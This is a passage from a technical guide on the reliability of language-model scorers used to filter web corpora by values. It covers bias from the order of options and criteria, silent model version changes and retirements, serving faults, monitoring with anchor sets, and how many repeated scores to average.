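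At temperature zero, the quarrel page scores 3 whether the score options are listed in ascending or descending order. The order changes the result only when the two most likely scores have nearly equal chances. For example, a page with chances of 10%, 46% and 44% would score 4 on the ascending list and 3 on the descending one.

### Whether mixed orders bring scores closer to people's

Xu and colleagues compared three ways of using ten calls per text: the ten balanced orders, ten random orders, and the normal order ten times. They averaged the ten scores and correlated the averages with human ratings of the stories and summaries. Balanced orders gave higher correlations than the repeated normal order in 8 of 12 combinations of model and collection, by up to 0.083, and were never detectably worse. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones.

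The benefit of mixing orders is only loosely related to the strength of a model's preference, though the team concludes that mixing helps mainly when the preference is strong. Gemma-3-12B had the second-strongest preference but gained nothing on the stories, while GPT-OSS-120B had the weakest and gained slightly on the summaries.

Part of the gain may come from averaging scores that vary, rather than from changing the order. At temperature zero, ten repeats of one prompt are nearly identical, so their average is close to a whole number. Ten different orders produce some 3s and some 4s, and their average can separate two stories that would both score 3. Results from Qwen3.5-9B support this explanation. On the stories, its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.22 to 0.31 at higher temperatures, although its preference for certain positions didn't weaken. Repeating the normal order at a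 temperature of 1 would have been a fairer comparison.

A few balanced orders are enough to get most of the improvement from using ten. Three captured 70% of it and five captured 87%, whereas repeating the normal order ten times captured only 8%.

This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who advise against listing the levels in random order. But they looked at scores from a single shuffled prompt, and Xu and colleagues averaged over several. One odd order can make a score worse even if an average over many orders is better. (The advice also has an exception in Li and colleagues' own results, where shuffling raised GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings on one collection from 0.567 to 0.595.)

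For a filter, changes in rank may matter more than correlation. When Xu and colleagues ranked four competing texts for each prompt or article, switching from the normal order to the balanced average changed which text ranked first in 15% to 41% of cases. Whole-number scores often tie, so some of these changes may only be broken ties.

### Which number means good

Some pipelines put the safe end of the scale at 0 and others at 5. It would be convenient if a developer could turn one scale into the other by subtracting the score from the top of the scale. Kim and colleagues tested this by changing "5 = excellent" to "1 = excellent" and leaving the criteria alone. They converted the reversed scores back with

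$$\tilde{s} = s_{\min} + s_{\max} - s$$

and counted how often they matched the normal ones. They also ran the normal prompt twice, as a baseline for repeat error.

GPT-4o-mini, which Maini and colleagues used to score web pages, had its scores for the summaries agree 90% of the time when the same prompt was repeated, but only 65% of the time when the scale was reversed. GPT-5.4, the stronger model, had agreement of 86% and 82%, so it was less consistent on repeats but much less sensitive to the direction of the scale. Reversing the scale lowered agreement below the repeat rate in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven models and five benchmarks.

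In one benchmark of many skills, safety was the second most affected. For most models, judging whether a summary agrees with its source was among the most consistent tasks. Kim and colleagues suggest that having a text to check against may help, but a value rubric doesn't provide one.

Averaging scores from the two directions cancels the bias completely only if the two errors are equal and opposite, which isn't guaranteed. When Kim and colleagues compared one call in each direction with two calls in the same direction, the mixed pair didn't clearly beat both same-direction pairs in any of 20 settings. A developer gains more by using one direction throughout and never comparing its scores with those from the other.

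### Several values in one call

A developer who wants scores for care, fairness and loyalty can request all three in one call or make a separate call for each. Chen and colleagues recommend one call, which they name "all@once". On the Reddit comments mentioned earlier, F1 was 0.03 to 0.25 higher with one call than with separate calls for each of the five moral foundations. For sanctity, it rose from 0.14 to 0.38.

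They think the labels inform one another. To test this, they had the model judge one foundation per call but also gave it the labels that the joint prompt had produced for the other four. F1 rose by 0.09 to 0.29 over plain separate calls, about as much as with the joint prompt.

However, the prompts also differed in wording, which weakens the comparison. The joint prompt introduced the comment as morality-related and named every foundation with its opposite, such as care and harm. The separate prompt contained only a question about whether the text expressed one foundation. Seeing the full list may have clarified what each term covers, even without the other labels. The halfway method included both the names and the labels, so it can't separate the two explanations.

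The argument for scoring each value in a separate call is that earlier scores can influence later ones. If a model gives a document 1 for honesty and then scores kindness in the same reply, the 1 may lower the kindness score. Psychologists call a similar problem in human raters the halo effect, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audits essay scorers for it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based scoring, cites work in which models failed to score criteria independently, and larger reasoning models were more prone to this.

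The order of the criteria matters too. Xu and colleagues asked for scores on all the story or summary criteria in one call and rotated the order of the criteria. In 58 of 60 tests, a criterion's score depended on its position. The gap between a criterion's scores in its best and worst positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model and collection, and reached 0.80. Qwen3.5-9B scored a story's power to engage readers 0.52 points above its average when that criterion came first and 0.25 below when it came fourth. Even GPT-OSS-120B, whose scores hardly changed with the position of the score options, had a gap of 0.54 on one criterion.

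Chen and colleagues reordered their five foundations and saw almost no change in AUC, the chance that a text with a given label ranks above one without it. If being listed first raises a foundation's probability equally for every text, its AUC stays the same. Both results can therefore be true, because criterion order may shift average scores a good deal while leaving the ranking within each criterion mostly intact. A filter with a fixed cutoff would still keep different pages when the order changed.

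A developer could choose between joint and separate calls by testing both with the same introduction and definitions. The test would need human scores for a few hundred pages. The developer would check how well the model's scores for each value agree with the human ones, and how strongly its scores for different values correlate with each other compared with the human scores. Some correlation is real. In the human labels that Chen and colleagues used, the association between two foundations ranged from 0.12 to 0.24, where 0 means none. If joint scores correlate at 0.6 and human scores at 0.2, the model's judgement of one value is probably affecting its score for the next. If the joint scores agree better with the human scores and show similar correlations, one call is cheaper and better.

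Until someone runs that test on web pages, separate calls are safer for a value that decides whether a page stays in the corpus. One joint call is reasonable for descriptive labels, as long as the order of the values rotates.

### The document before or after the rubric

Most language models used as scorers process each word using only the words before it. The rubric can therefore affect how the model processes the document only if the rubric comes first. If the document comes first, the model can still refer back to it when processing the rubric and writing its reply. This is a reason to expect the order to make some difference to the scores, but it doesn't show which order makes them more consistent or accurate.

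Li and colleagues put the rubric before the answer, and Xu and colleagues put it after the answer when they tested the order of the score levels. In both studies, scores depended on the order of the levels. Neither study compared the two layouts on the same texts, and the models differ too much to compare the layouts across studies.

Putting the rubric first saves computation when thousands of calls begin with the same 2,000-token rubric, because the software can process it once and reuse the result. But if the page is long, the rubric ends up far from the reply. Repeating the scale in one line after the page adds few tokens and may help.

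Older models often used text in the middle of a long prompt less well than text near either end. Newer models accept far longer prompts, but that doesn't prove they use every part equally well. A developer can test this with Maini and colleagues' worst-passage rubric by inserting the same hateful paragraph at the start, middle or end of 100 long, harmless pages. The correct score is the same for all three versions of a page, so any consistent difference between them comes from the paragraph's position.

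### Several documents in one prompt

With a 2,000-token rubric and 1,000-token pages, putting ten pages in one prompt reduces input from 3,000 tokens per page to 1,200. Reusing the processed rubric across separate calls achieves much of the same saving while keeping each page in its own prompt.

Mixing pages in one prompt is risky because each page the model has already scored becomes an example for the next. Li and colleagues began their study after adding one sample answer, with a score of 4, to a prompt for rating a financial assistant and seeing the scores of unrelated answers shift. In their experiments, when a prompt included a reference answer with a score from 1 to 4, three of the five models tended to give scores close to that score. The survey also cites work in which a model's criteria drifted with the combination of answers it saw. None of this work measures carry-over between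 web pages, but a mild page could plausibly get a better score after a hateful one, or a similarly low score because the model has just written a low number.

To measure carry-over, the developer scores the same 200 pages three times: alone, after a page that clearly scores 0, and after one that clearly scores 5. The difference between the last two averages is the effect of the neighbour. Comparing either with the average for the pages alone shows whether sharing a prompt also changes scores in general. If a pipeline has to put several pages in one prompt to save money, it should shuffle them into new groups for every repeat. Otherwise each page keeps the same neighbours, and the repeat test can't separate their influence from the page's own score.

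### Balancing the order

For a rubric with levels from 0 to 5, the developer can proceed as follows:

1. Write each level so that it makes sense on its own. A description such as "as above, but worse" fails once the list moves.
2. Keep the meaning of each number fixed, and change only the order of the lines.
3. Choose three to five orders from the twelve balanced ones, including some that run upwards and some that run downwards, and use the same set for every page.
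4. Make one call per order, as with ordinary repeats.
5. Save the order with each score, then average the scores without rounding.

Using the same set of orders for every page prevents score differences that arise only because one page got an order that tends to produce higher scores. It also lets the software process a few rubrics and reuse them, instead of processing thousands. If the prompt covers several values, the developer should change their order as well, pairing each order of the levels with a different order of the values. This takes far fewer calls than testing every combination.

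Before doing this on a whole corpus, the developer can score a few hundred pages near the cutoff in all twelve orders, with two repeats of each. If scores from different orders disagree no more often than scores from repeats of the same order, one fixed order is enough for that model. The developer should repeat the check whenever the model changes, because a new model may favour the other end of the list.

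## Model version updates, announced and silent

When a developer runs a scorer on another company's servers, that company controls the model. It may release a new version, point an existing name at a different model, change the software that runs the model, or withdraw the model. Any of these changes can prevent the developer from reproducing earlier scores.

| Change | Example | What the developer sees |
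|---|---|---|
| New version under a new name | Claude Sonnet 4.6 follows Sonnet 4.5 | Nothing changes until the developer edits the name in the request |
| Different model under an old name | OpenAI updates gpt-5-chat-latest | Requests look the same as before |
| Different serving software under the same name | A server picks tokens incorrectly | Often nothing |
| Withdrawal | OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o-mini | Requests fail |

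A name like gpt-5-chat-latest is an alias that the provider can point at a newer model at any time. A dated name such as gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 refers to one release, but the provider can still change the serving software or withdraw the model.

### Retirement dates

OpenAI's November 2026 list of retirements gives 14 January 2027 as the last day of GPT-4o-mini, the model that Maini and colleagues used to score web pages. After that, hardly anyone will be able to repeat the scoring, although OpenAI says it may sell some customers dedicated capacity beyond a shutdown date. Their classifier, trained on those scores, will still run. But if someone adds labels from the recommended replacement, gpt-6-luna, to its training set, the classifier will learn from two different scorers.

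GPT-4o-mini's listed notice date is 14 October 2026, three months before its shutdown. OpenAI's stated minimum notice is six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require less, and three months for specialised variants. Preview models may be shut down with about two weeks' notice. A program can look up a model's shutdown date through OpenAI's interface, which is safer than relying on someone to read the emails.

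Aliases can also cause confusion. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working after its dated version shut down, and which model it would then refer to. OpenAI now lists 11 December 2026 as the last day for both names.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* classifies models as active, legacy, deprecated or retired, and requests to a retired model fail. Its dates apply only to platforms that Anthropic operates, so a developer who uses Claude through another company needs to check that company's dates. In a November 2025 copy of the page's Chinese edition, *模型棄用*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model.

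### Five named version changes

*LLM Judges as Raters*, an August 2026 study by the independent researcher Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, provides the most direct evidence on new versions. Twelve models from four companies scored 2,377 student essays, including 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national exam and 1,400 essays in English. The models scored each essay at least three times at a temperature of 0.7. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting data, which made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The study took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

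The version comparisons use only the Portuguese essays. The exam has five criteria, each scored from 0 to 200 points in steps of 40, so the total runs from 0 to 1,000. Each criterion therefore has six levels, the same number as a value scale from 0 to 5.

| Old and new version | Average shift in total | Shift per criterion, in levels | Change in weighted kappa, 90% interval | Correlation with human scores |
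|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.23 | +0.025 to +0.059 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.67 | −0.128 to −0.090 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.10 | −0.021 to −0.001 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.63 | +0.122 to +0.172 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.36 | −0.013 to +0.030 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

A positive shift means that the newer version was more lenient. To test whether chance could explain the shifts, Sunkavalli repeatedly flipped the signs of the essay-by-essay differences at random, since noise is as likely to make a difference positive as negative. Each round of flipping gave an average difference for each of the five pairs, and Sunkavalli kept the largest. All five actual shifts were larger than 99% of these maximums. Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the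 next, so the direction of one shift doesn't predict the direction of another.

These were all named version changes, so they aren't evidence of silent ones. Sunkavalli tested a hypothesis of "silent drift", in which a new version becomes harsher or more lenient while its agreement with human scores stays the same. The data refuted it, since agreement changed in four of the five pairs and the result for the Llama pair was inconclusive.

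Quadratically weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa, penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two scores. A model that becomes uniformly harsher than the human graders therefore loses kappa even if it ranks the essays as well as before, so part of the change in kappa may reflect the change in severity. The correlations with human scores, which ignore uniform shifts, changed by at most 0.03. With Sonnet 4.6, the correlation rose slightly while the scores fell by 133 points. A developer who tracked only correlation would probably have missed all five shifts.

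The shifts also varied from essay to essay. For each pair of versions, Sunkavalli averaged an essay's three scores from each version and took the difference. The standard deviation of these differences ranged from 47 to 104 points. The average variance between repeat scores in the study, 1,877, would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 35. Subtracting the variance due to this noise leaves document-specific shifts with a standard deviation of about 31 to 98 points, or 0.16 to 0.49 levels per criterion. This estimate is very rough because some models were much noisier than others.

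Sunkavalli also had each model score the same 12 essays at a temperature of zero at the start, middle and end of the study, to detect whether a model had changed while keeping its name. The only change detected was a loss of access to Sonnet 4, which the provider restricted as a legacy model between the Portuguese and English runs. All 12 requests to it failed. Sunkavalli kept the model's Portuguese scores but has no English scores for it.

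Version changes could shift value scores more than essay scores, because companies deliberately retrain models on what to treat as harmful. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites work by Naser that traced changes in moral values across releases of 14 models. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested how often models try to persuade people of harmful things. Google's interface for Gemini changed twice while the researchers were designing the test, and older versions went out of service as new ones arrived. On topics such as physical violence, the latest version attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones. If a scorer changes similarly, it might start refusing to rate violent pages that its predecessor rated.

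### Changes without a new name

The longest record of silent change comes from Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Researchers used it for the same purpose as a value scorer, though it isn't a language model with a rubric. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it. In 29 of them, researchers used its scores to filter pretraining data. Jigsaw retrained the classifier without version numbers or a full record of changes.

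In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of model updates on the scores of about 100,000 web sentences. The collection's creators had used Perspective scores to pick 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the sentences in February 2023, at least two and a half years later.

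| Toxicity score | Sentences at first scoring | Sentences in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

A filter with a cutoff of 0.75 would have dropped about a fifth as many sentences with the later version as with the earlier one. The collection has a separate score for the opening of each sentence. The number of openings above 0.5 fell 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676 (the paper says 49%). Most of the movement was downwards, but 232 openings rose from below 0.5 to above it, which a uniform fall couldn't have caused.

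Scores from different dates also distorted comparisons. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, added new models over time but kept the old models' toxicity results. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the models' replies, the share of toxic replies changed for 13 of the 37 models, and 24 changed rank. One moved from 35th to 23rd. Comparisons within a corpus are distorted in the same way if the developer adds newly scored pages each year without rescoring the old ones.

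Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text. A developer who has a corpus filtered with Perspective can use these scores to compare a replacement with the old classifier, although they come from only some of Perspective's many versions.

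The model behind the alias gpt-5-chat-latest also appears to have changed a lot between August and October 2025. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how models respond to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In August, the alias showed about ten times as many bad behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, as good ones, such as pushing back. In October, the good behaviours outnumbered the bad by a similar ratio. Each result rests on only 14 conversations, and the August result came from another project's run of the same test. However, OpenAI's older GPT-4o alias behaved about the same in both months, so a difference in set-up is a less likely explanation.

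*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew attention to the problem by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The June version was also less willing to answer sensitive questions and made more formatting mistakes in code. These models are long out of date, but refusals and formatting mistakes are still worth tracking in a value scorer because pages that trigger them get no score.

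### Faults in the serving software

A model can also give worse answers when its weights haven't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that affected Claude models under their usual names in August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, the routing software sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A change on 29 August increased this share, which reached 16% in the worst hour.
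- From 25 August, a configuration error sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable, so that Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English reply.
- In late August, a change to the software that selects tokens exposed a fault in a compiler. The most probable token could then drop out of consideration, but only with certain batch sizes and configurations.

The compiler fault could be the most damaging for a scorer that replies with one digit, because the dropped token would be the model's most probable score. Anthropic had already found a related problem in December 2024, when the most probable token was occasionally dropped at a temperature of zero. The company doesn't report how any of these faults affected numerical ratings.

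Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), announced on 12 September that engineers had identified the root causes, more than five weeks after the first fault began. A developer who finished scoring a corpus in August would have learned of the faults afterwards.

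Faults that affect a small share of requests are hard to detect from outside. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers at random, 100 test calls have a 45% chance of missing those servers entirely, but a run over ten million pages would send about 80,000 pages to them. Anthropic's routing also tended to send follow-up requests to the same server, so a short test could run entirely on working servers while a longer job ran partly on faulty ones.

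### Tests of model identity

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sets out a general approach to formally testing whether an interface serves the advertised model. The tester collects replies to the same prompts from the interface and from a reference copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets could plausibly come from the same distribution. The researchers also released a million replies from five models, including versions with compressed weights.

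*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model. It considers several ways to detect this, including asking the model what it is, running benchmarks and comparing token probabilities. A dishonest provider could recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the real model, or mix replies from both models to weaken the evidence. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test designed to need few queries and to work against such a provider. One experiment replaced a growing share of replies from Google's Gemma 2 9B with replies from a copy that stored each weight in 4 bits.

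These tests need a trusted copy of the model, which developers can get for open models but not for GPT or Claude. With a closed model, they can only compare today's replies with earlier ones from the same interface. The tests also compare replies in general, while a filter depends only on the scores. Two systems may word their explanations differently but give the same scores, or they may differ only on hateful pages that the test prompts don't cover. Rescoring a fixed set of web pages checks the scores directly.

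### Monitoring with an anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed set of documents that the developer scores again at intervals to detect a change in the scorer. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend one for benchmarks like HELM, with all earlier results rescored if the anchors' scores change. For a value scorer, the procedure could be:

1. Save the text of about 200 pages: some drawn at random from the corpus, some from each level of the scale, and extra ones near the cutoff.
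2. Score every anchor three times with the pipeline's usual settings, then do the same on another day. The difference between the two days shows how much movement to expect when nothing is known to have changed.
3. During a large job, mix the anchors into the ordinary requests and score them daily, so that they are likely to reach the same servers as the corpus. Between jobs, score them again before adding new pages.
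4. Subtract each anchor's original average from its new one. Check the average difference, the spread of the differences, the number of anchors that crossed the cutoff, and the number of unreadable replies.
5. If something has changed, pause the job and score the anchors again before deciding which pages to rescore.

One check scores each of the 200 anchors three times. At 3,000 tokens per call, that uses about 1.8 million input tokens, which cost 27 cents at GPT-4o-mini's price.

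Comparing document by document makes the test much more sensitive than comparing two overall averages from different pages, because the large differences between pages cancel. If $D_d$ is the change in anchor *d*'s average, $\bar D$ the mean change over *m* anchors and $s_D$ the standard deviation of the changes, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar D}{s_D/\sqrt{m}}$$

Sunkavalli tried this test on the five version changes, using averages of three scores per essay. With 20 essays, the test had a power of at least 0.86 for four of the five shifts, meaning it would detect each one in at least 86% of random sets of that size. The fifth, a 19-point Opus shift, needed about 100 essays. When nothing had changed, the test raised a false alarm 4% to 6% of the time. This analysis was exploratory because it wasn't part of the registered plan. Monitoring kappa instead was less efficient. For the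 133-point Sonnet shift, it had a power of 0.77 with 20 essays and 0.93 with 50, and it didn't show how far scores had moved or in which direction.

A developer can estimate how many anchors a value scorer needs. For 80% power with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number is about

$$m \approx \frac{7.85\,s_D^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest average shift the developer wants to detect. Suppose the standard error of measurement is 0.5 points and document-specific shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3. With three scores per anchor at each date, $s_D$ is the square root of 2 × 0.25/3 + 0.09, or about 0.51. Detecting a shift of 0.25 points then takes about 32 anchors, and detecting 0.1 takes about 200. Anchors that always score 0 add little, because their scores can't fall any further.

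Frequent testing will produce false alarms. If the days were independent, a daily test at the 5% level would have had a 75% chance of at least one false alarm over the 27 days that Felipe and colleagues' pipeline ran. Testing at the 0.1% level reduces that chance to about 3% but needs roughly 2.2 times as many anchors for the same power.

The test also misses opposite shifts that cancel in the average. These shifts widen the spread of the differences, so the developer should compare that spread with the spread between the two original days. Kaplan calls this kind of comparison a null test and argues that studies of changing model behaviour need one. Chen, Zaharia and Zou made a similar comparison, and Kaplan notes that the same version gave different answers in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases.

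When the test finds no significant change, Kaplan recommends stating how large a change the test could have missed. With 50 anchors, an average difference of 0.02 and an $s_D$ of 0.51, the 95% interval runs from about −0.12 to +0.16. This interval excludes a shift of half a point but not a tenth of a point, so the result is reassuring only if shifts as small as a tenth don't matter.

### Putting two versions on one scale

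When a version changes, the cleanest solution is to rescore the whole corpus with the new one. If that costs too much, the developer can estimate the offset between versions from the anchors and subtract it from the new scores. To do this, the developer has to collect anchor scores from the old version before the provider withdraws that version.

Sunkavalli simulated a model update using the change from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. Without a correction, the same essays would appear 133 points worse after the update. Correcting each version with 100 anchor essays reduced the average error to −0.1 points. The correction from any single set of anchors is less exact, with an error within about 13 points in either direction in 95% of cases.

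Subtracting an offset, like moving the cutoff, can't correct for shifts that vary from document to document. In the essay data, it would leave the standard deviation of the differences between versions unchanged, at 47 to 104 points.

Calibrating the models against human scores had similar limits. Across the models, the typical error was 191 points with no correction, 167 with an offset from 10 essays, and 160 with an offset from 100. With Nova Lite and a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays failed despite a passing human score. An offset from 100 essays cut this to 10%, but the share that passed despite a failing human score rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified.

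A scorer may also use more or less of the scale after an update. Linear equating adjusts for both the average and the spread:

$$x' = \mu_{\text{old}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}(x-\mu_{\text{new}})$$

Suppose the anchors averaged 2.6 with a standard deviation of 1.2 under the old version, and 2.1 with a standard deviation of 1.0 under the new one. A new score of 4 becomes 4.9 with linear equating and 4.5 with a simple offset. In Sunkavalli's data, linear equating had a typical error of 154 points, compared with 160 for an offset, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores had a larger error, 178, because it fitted quirks of the 100 anchors.

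Both methods work poorly when each page has a single whole-number score. Suppose the new version scores pages half a point lower on average and the developer keeps pages at 3 or above. Adding half a point turns a 2 into 2.5 and a 3 into 3.5, so the same pages pass as without the correction, and those that fell from 3 to 2 are still rejected. Averaging over several scores, or over token probabilities, gives fractional scores that the correction can move across the cutoff.

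An offset may not transfer to other kinds of text. Sunkavalli found that some models' severity differed considerably between the Portuguese and English essays, though the two sets also differed in rubric and type of essay. If a web corpus contains news, forums and shop pages, the developer should check whether the offset is similar in each. Processing pages in random order also helps, because otherwise a change in the model halfway through the job could make one website or year look worse than another.

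### Keeping the model's weights

A developer who saves an open model's weights doesn't have to worry about aliases or retirement. The saved copy can score new pages years later, and other people can check the old scores using the same files. For a corpus that will grow over several years, this is a strong reason to choose an open model even if a hosted one agrees slightly better with human ratings.

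Saving the weights doesn't keep the rest of the scorer constant. Storing the weights at lower precision changes the calculation. New hardware, a software update or, as with repeats at temperature zero, a different batch size can also change it. An update may also change how the software formats the prompt. The developer should save the serving software, its settings and the prompt template along with the weights, and rescore the anchors after changing any of them. Sunkavalli's comparisons can't show how much these details matter, because they all ran on one hosted platform where the weights and serving software may have changed together.

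If another company hosts the open model, the developer can't be sure which copy the company runs. The identity tests are useful here because the developer can run the original weights as a reference.

A fixed scorer also becomes outdated. Hartmann and colleagues criticise Jigsaw for retraining Perspective silently but accept that it needed updates, since people invent new slurs and coded language. A saved model would keep giving the same low-risk score to a page whose coded insults came into use after the model was trained. Rescoring old anchors can't reveal this problem, so the developer also needs people to rate a sample of recent pages from time to time.

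## Averaging repeated scores, and what it cannot remove

The simplest way to make a value score more consistent is to score the document several times and take the average. This reduces repeat error at a predictable rate. It does not reduce shifts caused by something all the repeats share, such as the model, the wording of the rubric or the point where the software cuts the document. Those shifts are often larger than the repeat error.

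### The averaging rule

Suppose the developer scores document *d* under condition *c* a total of *k* times. In the notation of the first section, the average is

$$\bar{x}_{dc} = m_d + u_c + s_{dc} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k} e_{dcr}$$

The uniform shift *u* and the document-specific shift *s* are the same in every repeat, so both stay in the average in full. The repeat errors partly cancel. If they are independent and each has variance $\sigma_e^2$, their sum has variance $k\sigma_e^2$. Dividing the sum by *k* divides its variance by *k*², which leaves $\sigma_e^2/k$. The error variance of the average is therefore

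$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}}(k) = \sigma_u^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{k}$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_s^2$ measure how much the two shifts vary from one condition to another. Typical error is the square root of the variance, so four repeats halve the repeat error and it takes sixteen to halve it again.

Before using this formula, the developer has to decide what the score should estimate. Earlier sections set both shifts to zero under the reference conditions, which suits a developer who only wants this one scorer's long-run average rating of a page. But developers often choose a model and a wording somewhat arbitrarily from several suitable ones, and may want the average score across all the reasonable choices. In that case *m* is that average, and the developer's own set-up has shifts too.

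### How many repeats a given reliability takes

The Spearman-Brown formula applies the rule to the ICC, the share of score variance that lies between documents. Replacing the repeat variance with $\sigma_e^2/k$ and simplifying gives

$$\mathrm{ICC}_k = \frac{k\,\mathrm{ICC}}{1+(k-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}$$

In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro check 20 plans for an asteroid-mining mission against 26 yes-or-no criteria, five times each. The ICC was 0.748 for a single run. From that, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 3.740 / 3.992 = 0.937 for the average of five runs, which matches the reported figure. The match confirms the algebra but isn't evidence from new runs, because both figures are usually calculated from the same mean squares. With only 20 plans, the single-run figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.59 to 0.87. The interval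 for the average is 0.88 to 0.97.

Turned round, the formula gives the number of repeats needed for a target reliability *R*:

$$k = \frac{R}{1-R}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{ICC}}{\mathrm{ICC}}$$

Yagubyan found an ICC of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini, so averaging three repeats is enough for a reliability of 0.80, and averaging seven is enough for 0.90. GPT-4.1-mini had an ICC of 0.77, so it needs two repeats for 0.80 and three for 0.90.

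For a target of 0.80, the first fraction is 4. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) gives the same rule for studies of which brands chatbots recommend: the number of runs needed is four times the variance between repeats divided by the variance between questions. That number depends heavily on how different the questions are. Across 250 distinct questions, one or two runs were enough. For five versions of a single question about gifts, averaging five runs gave a reliability of only 0.27, which implies that about 54 runs are needed to reach 0.80. The interval for that estimate is 0.00 to 0.52, so the data are compatible with 19 runs being enough or with no number of runs being enough.

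The first version of that paper recommended fixed numbers of runs. Żatuchin withdrew those recommendations after finding that the reliability estimates behind them came from synthetic data. (Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method.) No fixed number could suit every corpus, because the ICC depends on the documents. A developer can estimate the ICC from a few hundred pages of the corpus to be scored.

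### A worked example from 0 to 5

Suppose a scorer rates documents from 0 to 5. The variance between documents is 1.0, the repeat variance is 0.25, and the document-specific shifts have a variance of 0.15. The developer has already corrected the uniform shift with an anchor set.

| Repeats | Error variance | Typical error, in points | Reliability across conditions | ICC from repeats under one condition |
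|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.275 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.2125 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.175 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| No limit | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.87 | 1 |

The error variance never falls below 0.15, so the reliability across conditions never exceeds 1.0 / 1.15 = 0.87. The first four repeats provide most of the possible improvement, and the next six raise reliability by only 0.03.

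An ordinary repeat test would make this scorer look better than it is. Every repeat of a page includes the same document-specific shift, so the test counts the shift as a real difference between pages. The between-document variance then appears to be 1.15, and the ICC approaches 1 with more repeats. A developer who relied on that figure would think ten repeats had removed nearly all the error, but averaging can't remove 0.15 of the original 0.40.

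Using different conditions for the calls does reduce the shifts. With *c* conditions and *r* repeats under each, the error variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{c} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{c\,r}$$

Four calls under one condition give an error variance of 0.2125, while one call under each of four conditions gives 0.10. The second design has a reliability of 0.91, which is higher than unlimited repeats under one condition could reach. The 0.10 figure depends on treating the shifts under different conditions as unrelated, which is rarely quite true when the conditions are different models.

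### How the target changes the result

Researchers call this kind of calculation generalizability theory. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, explain its two stages. A generalizability study estimates how much each source, such as the rater or the task, adds to the variance of the scores. A decision study then uses those estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be with other numbers of raters or tasks. Song, Lee and Jiao applied the theory to 120 student texts in Chinese, scored by two people and seven language models. The human scores were more reliable overall than the model scores, and combining the two improved reliability.

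The most useful variances for a developer come from the Portuguese essays in *LLM Judges as Raters*, which all 12 models scored out of 1,000.

| Source of variance | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Essay topic | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essay, within its topic | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Model (overall severity) | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Model by topic | 245 | 1.0% |
| Model by essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repeat | 1,877 | 7.8% |

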